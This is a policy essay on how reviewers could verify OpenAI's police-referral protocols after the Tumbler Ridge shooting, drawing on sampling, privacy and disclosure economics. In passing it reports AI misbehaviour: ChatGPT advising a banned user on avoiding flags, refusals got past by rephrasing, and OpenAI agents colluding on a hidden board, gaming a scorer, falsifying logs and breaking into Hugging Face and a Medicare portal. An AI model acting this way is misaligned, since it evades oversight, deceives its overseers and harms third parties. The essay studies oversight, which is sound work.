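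Nobody should test police referrals without OpenAI's cooperation, because a successful test could send officers to somebody's door over an invented threat. With that cooperation, the institute could test them safely. It would write a set of conversations, some dangerous and some merely alarming, and enter them through ordinary-looking accounts. OpenAI would record whether its software flagged each conversation, how long a reviewer took to read it and what the reviewer decided. The reviewers could not be told which conversations were fake, but a manager who knew about the test would stop any referral before it reached the police.

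Keeping the test secret from the reviewers would limit its size. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so 300 invented threats in one quarter could more than double the usual number of referrals, and the reviewers would surely notice. Twenty would be easier to hide, but even if the reviewers caught all of them, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share they miss would be about 14 per cent.

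## How can a reviewer tell whether the protocols are followed?

OpenAI's staff have already judged many real threats, and the records of those decisions are the main evidence of operating effectiveness, meaning whether people followed a procedure and whether it worked. A reviewer can learn little about everyday practice from twenty invented threats.

### The evidence of practice

The fullest record is the case file, which contains the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation, the notes of everyone who read them and the outcome. A second reader can use it to decide the case again. For the account OpenAI banned in June 2025, the file would also help to establish how staff interpreted the messages. Mother Jones (2026) reported in April that company leaders, not the staff who debated the case, decided that it fell short of the threshold. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs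 put image ahead of safety* (2026), one of the families' lawsuits alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". That seems to conflict with O'Leary's statement that staff saw no credible and imminent planning, but software applied the label, and "planning" may just be part of a broad category's name.

A decision log holds less detail about each case but should cover every case, with the date, who read it, the version of the rules and the result. A reviewer can use the log to count decisions. If one employee dismisses twice as many cases as a colleague with a similar workload, the criteria probably leave too much to individual judgment. If OpenAI loosened its test for referrals and the number of referrals barely changed, staff may still be applying the old test. The reviewer can also compare the log with a list that OpenAI doesn't control,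 such as the RCMP's record of the referrals it received.

A reviewer can make a cruder check from staffing figures, without access to anyone's conversations. Suppose a company promises that a trained person reads every serious flag, and its software raises 1,000 of them a day. At ten minutes each, that is about 167 hours of reading, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If the roster shows eight people, they are skimming or the queue is growing, even if the protocol requires careful review.

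Response times matter because some threats develop within hours. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's last exchanges with ChatGPT took place on the day of the attack. An average can hide long delays, since a team that reads most flags within an hour may leave the weekend's flags until Monday. A reviewer should therefore ask for the slowest response times as well as the typical ones.

Interviews help to explain the numbers, but employees' impressions can be far from the facts. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts METR's estimate that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice its earlier pace. The two figures measure different things, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.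 A reviewer at OpenAI who heard that staff "always" escalate threats of violence should also treat that claim as very loose evidence until they find support for it in the log.

Incident reports record the failures a company has noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the technical blog ai.rud.is, highlights Anthropic's admission that a classifier had an eleven-month gap, which the company did not notice at the time. The disclosure led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who read only the description of the safeguards during those months would have had no reason to suspect the gap. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging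 Face breach* (2026). Because those reports cover the behaviour of models, they might not include a case in which staff failed to refer a dangerous user.

A staged test can show whether a control works when somebody is trying to defeat it. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI agent, and METR (2026) reported that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they would cover an AI's reasoning. A reviewer could not easily have predicted either finding from a description of the monitors.

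All this evidence needs dates, because a procedure that works one month can fail the next. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of four developers, gives its assessment period as 16 February to 16 March. A conclusion that OpenAI "follows its protocol" means little unless it also states the period it covers.

### How many cases would a reviewer have to read?

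The most valuable exercise is to reread cases that staff closed without calling the police. A reviewer couldn't read all of them, but a fairly small random sample can reveal a common mistake.

Suppose staff should have referred 1 per cent of the cases they closed. The chance that 299 closed cases drawn at random were all decided correctly is then 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent, so a sample of that size has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. The same arithmetic applies to a run of model tests with no failures, but it is better justified here because a company can list the cases it has closed and let an outsider draw from the list at random.

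| Share of closed cases that staff should have referred | Random sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time at 30 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |

One person could read 299 cases in about a month, so even a small institute could do it. But finding a mistake is easier than measuring how common mistakes are. If the reviewer found three among the 299, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 3 per cent. Across 50,000 closed cases, that range would mean between 100 and 1,500 people whom staff should have reported.

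The guarantee no longer holds if the company picks the sample. If 100 of 10,000 closed cases contained mistakes, a company that knew which ones could hand over the other 9,900 without revealing a mistake. An honest company can also mislead the reviewer. An employee asked for "good examples" will naturally choose cases with tidy notes and clear outcomes, which are the cases staff were least likely to get wrong.

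Random sampling also works poorly for very rare mistakes. If only five of those 10,000 closed cases deserved a referral, a sample of 299 would have about a 14 per cent chance of including any of them. A reviewer can do better by also reading all of the closest calls, such as cases that staff escalated and then dropped, or disagreed about. The shooter's first account would very likely have been in that group, since about a dozen employees reportedly reviewed it, but it would have had only a 3 per cent chance of appearing in the random sample. This approach works only if the log records escalations and disagreements, and a company that fears lawsuits has some reason not to write them down.

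Someone also has to decide what counts as a mistake. OpenAI's decision on the shooter's account may have been correct under the June 2025 criteria. Two readers could assess the same decision separately, one using the old criteria and the other using the new, to tell whether a rule was misapplied or the rule itself was bad.

### Checking OpenAI's look back at old cases

This kind of check suits OpenAI's promise to re-examine the cases it had already flagged. No results seem to be public. Once OpenAI says it has finished, the institute could ask for a list of every case in the period, remove the ones that OpenAI referred, and draw 299 at random from the rest. If its reviewers found that none of the 299 met the new criteria, the institute could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the unreferred cases did.

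That would be a real but modest finding, because if OpenAI left 20,000 cases closed, a miss rate just under 1 per cent could still mean it had missed almost 200 people. The institute would also have to check that the list was complete, perhaps by asking the police for the names of people known to have made threats on ChatGPT and checking that any of their accounts OpenAI had flagged were on the list. It would also need to know whether OpenAI still had the conversations, because nobody can rejudge a case once the company has deleted the messages.

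The larger gap is that the promise covers only cases OpenAI had flagged, so a reviewer would never see the cases that the software failed to flag. Sampling ordinary conversations instead would be impractical, because if 120 of 1.2 billion users are dangerous, as assumed earlier, a reviewer would need to look at about 30 million random users for a 95 per cent chance of including one of the 120.

Working backwards from known events is more practical. When police charge somebody with planning an attack, they can ask whether the suspect used a chatbot, and the company can check how its software classified the account. A reviewer would learn more about missed threats from ten such cases than from ten thousand random conversations, although the cases would be biased towards people the police had caught. A company can also run a newer, more sensitive detector over its old data. OpenAI did something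 like this with its own AI agents in the summer of 2026, and found a break-in at an Australian government website that it had missed for weeks.

### What Mother Jones found in the two accounts

Most of what the public knows about the shooter's use of ChatGPT comes from Mark Follman's article in Mother Jones, published seven months after the attack. Follman told Vennavally-Rao that he had read much of the chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter.

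Follman reported that the two accounts contained long fantasies about mass killings, discussions of firearms and explosives, graphic images the user had uploaded, and talk of becoming notorious. ChatGPT sometimes refused requests, but the user got past the refusals by repeating the requests or changing them slightly. After OpenAI banned the first account, the user opened the second and told ChatGPT what had happened. The chatbot explained why the company's systems had flagged the earlier conversations and advised the user on how to avoid being flagged again.

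OpenAI has not said whether its systems ever flagged the second account. According to OPB, the company says it was unaware of the account until after the shooting, but the systems could still have flagged it. Nobody might have read the flag, or a reviewer could have closed it without realising that OpenAI had already banned the user. In either case, the company could truthfully say that it didn't know the banned user was back.

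The magazine article is limited evidence. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine does not disclose its sources, so outsiders can't tell who supplied the material or what was missing from it. A journalist is also most likely to quote the most alarming passages of a long chat history. Still, the article's claims are specific, and OpenAI could correct any errors by describing the records it holds.

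The table shows whether a review of OpenAI's protocols would have found any of this, assuming the reviewer had only the complete written rules.

| Fact | What the written rules would have revealed | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff debated a referral and leaders decided against one | At most, who had the authority to decide | The case file, internal messages and interviews |
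| The banned user came back with a second account | That OpenAI had a system for detecting this, perhaps with its known weaknesses | A search for linked accounts, or tests of the detection system |
| ChatGPT advised the user on avoiding flags | Probably a rule against doing so | The conversation, or a tester who posed as a banned user |
| Small changes to a request got past refusals | Nothing beyond the intended behaviour | Tests of the model |
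| Whether OpenAI's systems flagged the second account | Nothing | Logs from the detection system |

A protocol review would not have established any of these facts for certain. It could have raised good questions about the first two, since a careful reader might have noticed that the criteria for a referral were vague or that a banned user could return fairly easily. The chatbot's advice on avoiding flags is the hardest to anticipate from documents. People writing the model's rules think about dangerous requests, and people writing the rules for bans think about accounts, so they can both miss the case of a banned user who asks the chatbot about the ban. Canada's institute could have tested for this without OpenAI's permission if anyone had thought of it, and it can test for it now.

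### When outsiders corrected a company's account

Three episodes from 2026 show how much a company's own description can leave out, sometimes because of the wording the company chose and sometimes because the company did not know the missing facts.

Anthropic's case depended on one number, the factor by which AI had sped up its research. The company's public risk report of August 2026 called the speed-up significant but put it below two. METR also had the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but also called an overall factor above two "plausible". METR used the private figures to make its own calculation and got 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

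The public sentence was true, but it made a close call sound reassuring. This mattered because the company's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

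METR made that correction partly by comparing two versions of a document, which is about the least demanding form of inside access. It also used unreleased test scores, internal training metrics and interviews between 12 August and 29 October. Even with this access, most of the team judged that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

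Other METR researchers had reviewed a different section of the same risk report two weeks earlier, using much less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that they had worked from the internal report alone and called their review "relatively lightweight". A reader could not tell from the titles alone that the other team had spent weeks with the company's data. Canada's institute could usefully make the same kind of disclosure about the evidence behind its own reviews.

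The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had deep access within narrow limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the records of the AI agents that had broken out of a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents did not need to steal the test answers, because they had already worked out how to produce them. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

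OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the inquiry's researchers read came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. In a letter to Altman, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July and that the tests had continued each time. His complaint raises the question of whether people followed a procedure, which an inquiry focused on the agents' behaviour was unlikely to answer.

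OpenAI deserves some credit for what it did within those limits. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, the second time with a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read by hand, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Reviewers could read a few hundred user cases by hand. METR also found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, which is a reason to check any log against a second record before trusting it.

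METR wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. An institute that depends on OpenAI's consent would feel the same pressure, and probably more if the minister had already promised a report.

A company can also be honestly mistaken about its own conduct. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether a breach there had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. If a government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents had attacked anyone, OpenAI could have honestly answered no and been wrong.

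The third episode took longer to come out. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
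|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the incident after a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

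Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long". He had a point, since the company waited about four weeks after documenting the breach and then wrote to an address meant for tips from the public. But most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, and the government was responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

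A police referral has the same four intervals: from the message to the flag, from the flag to the decision, from the decision to the call, and from the call to an officer acting on it. OpenAI's new contact point with the RCMP can shorten only the last two. A reviewer needs all the timestamps, including those held by the police, to find out where time is lost.

### Should officials read users' conversations?

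The best evidence of whether developers follow their protocols is also the most private, because it includes users' conversations with chatbots. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and thoughts they would never act on, and they have not agreed to let government officials read those conversations. Most flagged users are probably harmless, so a random sample of closed cases would mostly show innocent people at their angriest or most unhappy. If people knew officials might read their messages, some would stop confiding in chatbots, including a few whom a chatbot might have persuaded to get help.

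Canada's institute raises a particular difficulty because it is part of a government department. If its officials could read conversations by agreement, a review of the company could become a way around the legal process that OpenAI normally requires before it gives American authorities a user's data. Officials would also find it hard to ignore a closed case that looked like a live threat. If they started passing such cases to the police, they would be doing police work on people whom nobody had grounds to suspect.

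Redaction only partly protects users' privacy, because a long conversation can identify a person even after OpenAI removes names, addresses and employers. It can also remove details the reviewer needs. Whether a threat is credible may depend on the named school, the distance to it or the user's history with a particular teacher. Replacing details with neutral descriptions, such as "a school the user attended", would keep more of the meaning, but it would take more work and the reviewer would have to trust OpenAI to describe them fairly.

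Reading in a secure room is more promising. The institute's staff would go to OpenAI's premises, read the files on the company's machines and leave with only their scores and notes. The Hugging Face inquiry shows that this is workable, because OpenAI let the researchers read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and controlled how much they could quote. However, those transcripts came from AI agents, which don't have privacy to lose in the way users do. If the files were user conversations, a secure room would limit copying and leaks, but strangers would still read them.

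A body that already has a right to the material could also do the reading. The federal Privacy Commissioner, who has investigated OpenAI, can require companies to produce personal information and must keep it confidential. The commissioner's staff could read the sample and give the institute only the totals. They would need help from people who know how to assess threats of violence, and they might be more alert to needless referrals than to missed ones.

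These safeguards don't remove the objection, but they make it much weaker for a review of 299 cases than for open-ended access to everything OpenAI flags. OpenAI's staff have already read the conversations in those 299 cases, and it seems reasonable to let a few more people read them under strict rules to learn whether the company reports the right people. The institute should decide beforehand what its readers will do if they find a live threat. The simplest rule is to return the case to OpenAI for an immediate second decision and record the outcome.

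Privacy is an even weaker reason for withholding the June 2025 file. The user is dead, a magazine has described the conversations, and the police already have the account's activity. OpenAI could black out the names of other people and of junior staff. That would leave the record of how the company made its decision, which is the part that could harm it most in court.

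## When does voluntary disclosure work, and when does it fail?

OpenAI has a good reason to keep the June 2025 file private, because the families' lawyers want it. But economists have a well-known argument that companies in this position will disclose almost everything, since people assume the worst about any company that stays silent. The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, which for an AI company depends on what the company knows, who can check that information, and what the company loses by disclosing it.

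### Why silence can look like guilt

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of research on how sellers reveal quality, calls it the "unraveling result".

Suppose five AI companies have each measured the share of dangerous users their software misses, and the figures are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. If nobody publishes, outsiders can only assume that each company has the average, 30 per cent. The companies at 10 and 20 per cent look worse than they are, so they publish. The three silent companies now average 40 per cent, so the one at 30 publishes too. The last two average 45 per cent, so the one at 40 publishes. Only the company at 50 per cent is still silent, and outsiders can work out its figure.

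If this always happened, governments would need no disclosure laws. But the result assumes that outsiders can verify what a company publishes, that publishing is free, and that everyone knows each company has the figure. The audience also has to notice which companies haven't published, draw the right conclusion, and agree on which figures are good.

In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player had private information and chose whether to show it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, which a minister dealing with one company for the first time does not get.

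American shoppers seem to have made the same mistake. Before a law required nutrition labels, many makers of high-fat salad dressing didn't disclose how much fat it contained. Dranove and Jin recount that sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once the law forced disclosure, which suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the worst.

Police referrals raise a further difficulty because people disagree about whether a high number is good. It may reassure a parent but alarm someone who confides violent thoughts to ChatGPT. A company could lose customers by publishing either a high or a low number, so if it publishes nothing, outsiders learn little about which it has.

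### What a company loses by telling

Now suppose disclosure has a price. Put quality on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with companies spread evenly along it, and let disclosure cost an amount *c* on the same scale. If every company below a threshold *T* stays silent, people assume that a silent company has the average quality of that group, *T*/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

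*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*

In a simple case of a condition that Smith sets out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, if the cost of disclosure is 0.1, the worst fifth of companies stay silent, and nobody can tell how bad any one of them is. If the cost is 0.5 or more, no company discloses.

Legal liability is a particular problem for voluntary disclosure because the risk is usually greatest for the companies with the most to hide. A file showing that staff weighed a hard case carefully might help a company in court, but one showing that managers ignored a clear warning could be ruinous. Giving the file to a government institute in confidence may not remove that risk, since plaintiffs could ask a court for whatever the institute received.

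Raising the penalty for withholding information doesn't always increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, modelled a seller who must pay damages if buyers later discover that the seller withheld an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of getting caught, made the seller disclose less often. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset sold without an estimate, which makes withholding the estimate more profitable. The result may not apply to fines that companies pay to a government.

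Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for telling investors late. OpenAI may have had similar reasons for telling the police about the shooter's second account, which investigators might have found anyway.

### What if the company doesn't know?

A company can also stay silent because it has nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt future earnings. In his model, outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding information or has none, and a manager who has none can't prove that.

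Let *p* be the probability that a company has evidence of its quality, again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Companies whose evidence puts them below a threshold *t* hide among those that have none. Out of all companies, a share 1 − *p* have no evidence, and their average quality is ½. A share *pt* are hiding bad evidence, and their average is *t*/2. A company exactly at the threshold gains nothing by speaking, so *t* must equal the average quality of the whole silent group:

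*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is:

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

With a thousand companies and *p* = 0.5, the disclosure threshold is 0.41. Five hundred companies have no evidence to disclose, and they average 0.5. Of the other five hundred, the 207 below 0.41 stay silent and average 0.21. Together, the 707 silent companies average 0.41, so a company at that level gains nothing by disclosing.

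| Chance that a company has evidence | Quality below which it hides the evidence | Share of companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If half of all companies have evidence, a reviewer who accuses a silent one of hiding something will be right about three times in ten. If 99 per cent have it, the reviewer will be right nine times in ten. A government that cannot compel an answer can therefore still get more disclosure by making it harder for companies to claim believably that they have no evidence. Canada's institute could ask OpenAI to agree, before anybody knows the result, to have second readers check a sample of closed cases and to confirm when the check is finished. If OpenAI then withheld the error rate, the institute could reasonably take that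 as bad news.

A company can avoid this pressure by never measuring, and a duty to disclose can make that more tempting. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might study side effects less if it had to publish everything it found. An agreement with OpenAI should therefore cover what the company measures as well as what it shares.

### Claims that nobody can check

In all these models, a company can withhold the truth but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts that assumption with "cheap talk", in which the speaker can say anything without a direct penalty. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

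Suppose a company misses 20 per cent of dangerous users and wants officials to think the figure is slightly lower. If officials believed exact numbers, the company would say 15. Officials would learn to add five points, so it would say 10, and soon they would learn nothing from the numbers. A vague claim, such as "low" rather than "high", can still be credible if the company wants to look slightly better but not far better. It might worry, for example, that officials would otherwise rely on it too heavily and blame it for the next attack. The closer the two sides' interests, the more precise the claims can be. A company that simply wants to look as safe as possible can't credibly convey anything this way.

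O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the banned account today was close to cheap talk at the time, because the government had neither the messages nor the criteria, although a false statement to a minister would be embarrassing if it came out. The theory also offers a more charitable explanation for why OpenAI's promises to Canada were vague. An honest company whose interests differ from the government's may be unable to make a precise promise believable until someone can check it.

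These models suggest that the institute should interpret a refusal differently depending on what it asked for.

| Request | Could the institute check the answer? | Does OpenAI have it? | What would OpenAI risk? | What would a refusal suggest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current referral criteria | Yes, against a sample of cases | Yes | Little, if the institute keeps them confidential | Probably that the criteria are weak or very loose |
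| File on the June 2025 ban | Partly, against the account activity the police hold | Almost certainly | A great deal, in court | Little, because any cautious lawyer would advise it |
| Share of closed cases that staff should have referred | Yes, by rereading a sample | Unknown | Bad publicity and more lawsuits | Either a bad figure or no figure |
| Plans for better detection | Not until OpenAI carries them out | Yes | Little | Little, and agreement would prove little too |

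### Does the threat of a law help?

Companies also disclose voluntarily to avoid harsher regulation. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate only if it fails. They pictured the options as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, where most cases end, followed by warnings, fines and, at the top, the loss of a licence. Companies cooperate partly because they know the regulator can impose the more severe penalties. The regulator also has to ease off when companies behave well, or they gain nothing by cooperating.

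Solomon said he had told OpenAI that all options were on the table and that it must "protect our children or the hammer comes down" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). The hammer was presumably a new law, and he had very few options between that and another meeting. A regulator could impose a modest fine for one late report, but a minister can't plausibly threaten an act of Parliament over it.

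A threat also works only if cooperating can change the outcome. Suppose disclosure would cost a company $5 million and a new law would cost it $100 million. Disclosure pays only if it reduces the chance of the law by more than five percentage points. If the law is almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail, disclosure is unlikely to reduce its chances by that much. Solomon's leverage was probably greatest in March, while the government was angry and undecided. To keep this kind of leverage, a government has to stay willing to legislate without seeming to have already decided.

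The threat of legislation also applies to every company at once, so if OpenAI's cooperation persuades Canada not to legislate, competitors that disclosed nothing avoid the law too. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses this free riding and two other weaknesses of voluntary schemes: bad performers may join to deflect scrutiny, and members may not make the effort they promise.

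Companies tend to weaken or drop promises that carry no penalties when keeping them becomes expensive. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger line. In the same months, as American and European compliance deadlines approached, those four companies and xAI published fuller safety frameworks. The timing suggests that the coming laws had some effect, though the companies also had more to write about because their models were more capable. Still, some of the frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

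A new law can also end a voluntary commitment. The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 said they would keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. If those regulations required less than the commitments did, companies could disclose less than before. A law also has to make compliance worthwhile. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms weigh the costs and benefits of obeying a duty to disclose, as they do with any other decision.

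### How AI companies have kept their promises

The best evidence on AI companies concerns those White House commitments, which fifteen companies made in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. The eight commitments covered subjects such as testing models for danger, protecting them from theft and sharing information with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, counting only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately made each of the 480 scoring decisions and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

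The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of their score reflects practices they would have followed anyway.

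The scores on individual indicators are more informative than the overall average. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to market them. On protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with the US centre's predecessor. This commitment was the closest to what Canada wants, and there was no public evidence that the other 14 companies had met it.

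OpenAI missed five indicators, one of which is directly relevant to the Canadian case. The companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful use. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Wang and colleagues found enough evidence for Google and Inflection but not for OpenAI. Their evidence ends six months before OpenAI's staff reportedly argued over the shooter's account and leaders made the decision.

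A zero in this study means the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence that a company kept a promise. The company may have kept it without publishing anything. Some high scores are equally uninformative. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they produce neither. Still, the White House had not set up a system to monitor the commitments, so most people could judge the companies only by public evidence.

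At the Seoul summit in May 2024, twenty companies made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They had not done so even though publication is probably the easiest part of the promise to enforce through embarrassment, since anyone can check whether a framework exists. The promise not to develop or deploy is much harder to check, and the weakened pause pledges suggest that it is also less likely to last.

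In 2023, the Canadian government introduced a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. Wang and colleagues say it covers accountability, safety, fairness, human oversight and robustness. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether the signatories followed it, so after three years the government has little evidence from its own experience about how well such promises work.

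### A voluntary programme that outsiders could check

The chemical industry is a better test, because outsiders had years of data on what its members did. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' trust in chemical companies was already falling, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989, the industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that such codes arose only in industries that citizens and the government regarded as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

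Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, but nobody outside checked whether they had. Members assessed their own progress once a year and chose their own targets. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used toxic emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production. This let them track from year to year how clean each firm was for its line of business.

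Large firms, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than other firms, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, that gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

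Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so many members could have advertised real progress since joining. Only a comparison with non-members showed that the programme had probably not caused it. Similarly, OpenAI's safeguards may well improve after its promises to Canada for unrelated reasons.

King and Lenox could make that comparison only because a law had forced both members and non-members to report their emissions. No comparable public record exists for violent users or police referrals. If several AI companies promised Canada better referral protocols, researchers couldn't do a similar study ten years later unless somebody had made the companies keep and publish consistent figures.

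The nuclear industry had more success with a similar programme. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the American industry's self-regulatory body with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. That body could call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees described as its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and one of those cases ended with a shutdown order. The nuclear industry was also smaller and less competitive than the chemical industry, which may explain part of the programme's success. Canada's institute has no comparable regulator to call on if OpenAI's referral protocol turns out to be poor.

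Responsible Care later improved. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the industry resisted the study's findings at first, then added outside verification and a way to discipline members. His later research suggests that the changes helped. He is describing the influence of his own work, but the sequence is plausible, and it means that a voluntary scheme can add enforcement if outsiders can show that it has none.

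Weak verification can do harm. Dranove and Jin describe a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites as trustworthy without checking them thoroughly. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the uncertified ones. If a review is easy to pass, the companies that most need a good reputation have the strongest reason to ask for it.

### What voluntary oversight does well

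The best argument for voluntary disclosure is speed. Solomon announced OpenAI's commitments 22 days after the shooting. More than a month later, ministers had still not decided whether their online harms bill would cover chatbots. If OpenAI changed even one decision about a dangerous user in the meantime, voluntary disclosure achieved something that a better law two years later could not.

Companies may also be more candid with a reviewer who can't punish them. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI supplied fuller transcripts when the researchers found gaps. A company facing a prosecutor would probably have had its lawyers decide what to hand over. Companies may become less candid after an unwelcome finding, but when nobody yet understands the problem, a frank conversation may be more useful than complete, carefully worded answers.

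Voluntary access can also go further than the law requires. No AI law now in force seems to guarantee an outsider the employee-like access that METR has at Anthropic. Such access would be hard to write into a statute because lawmakers would have to define in advance what an evaluator might need to see.

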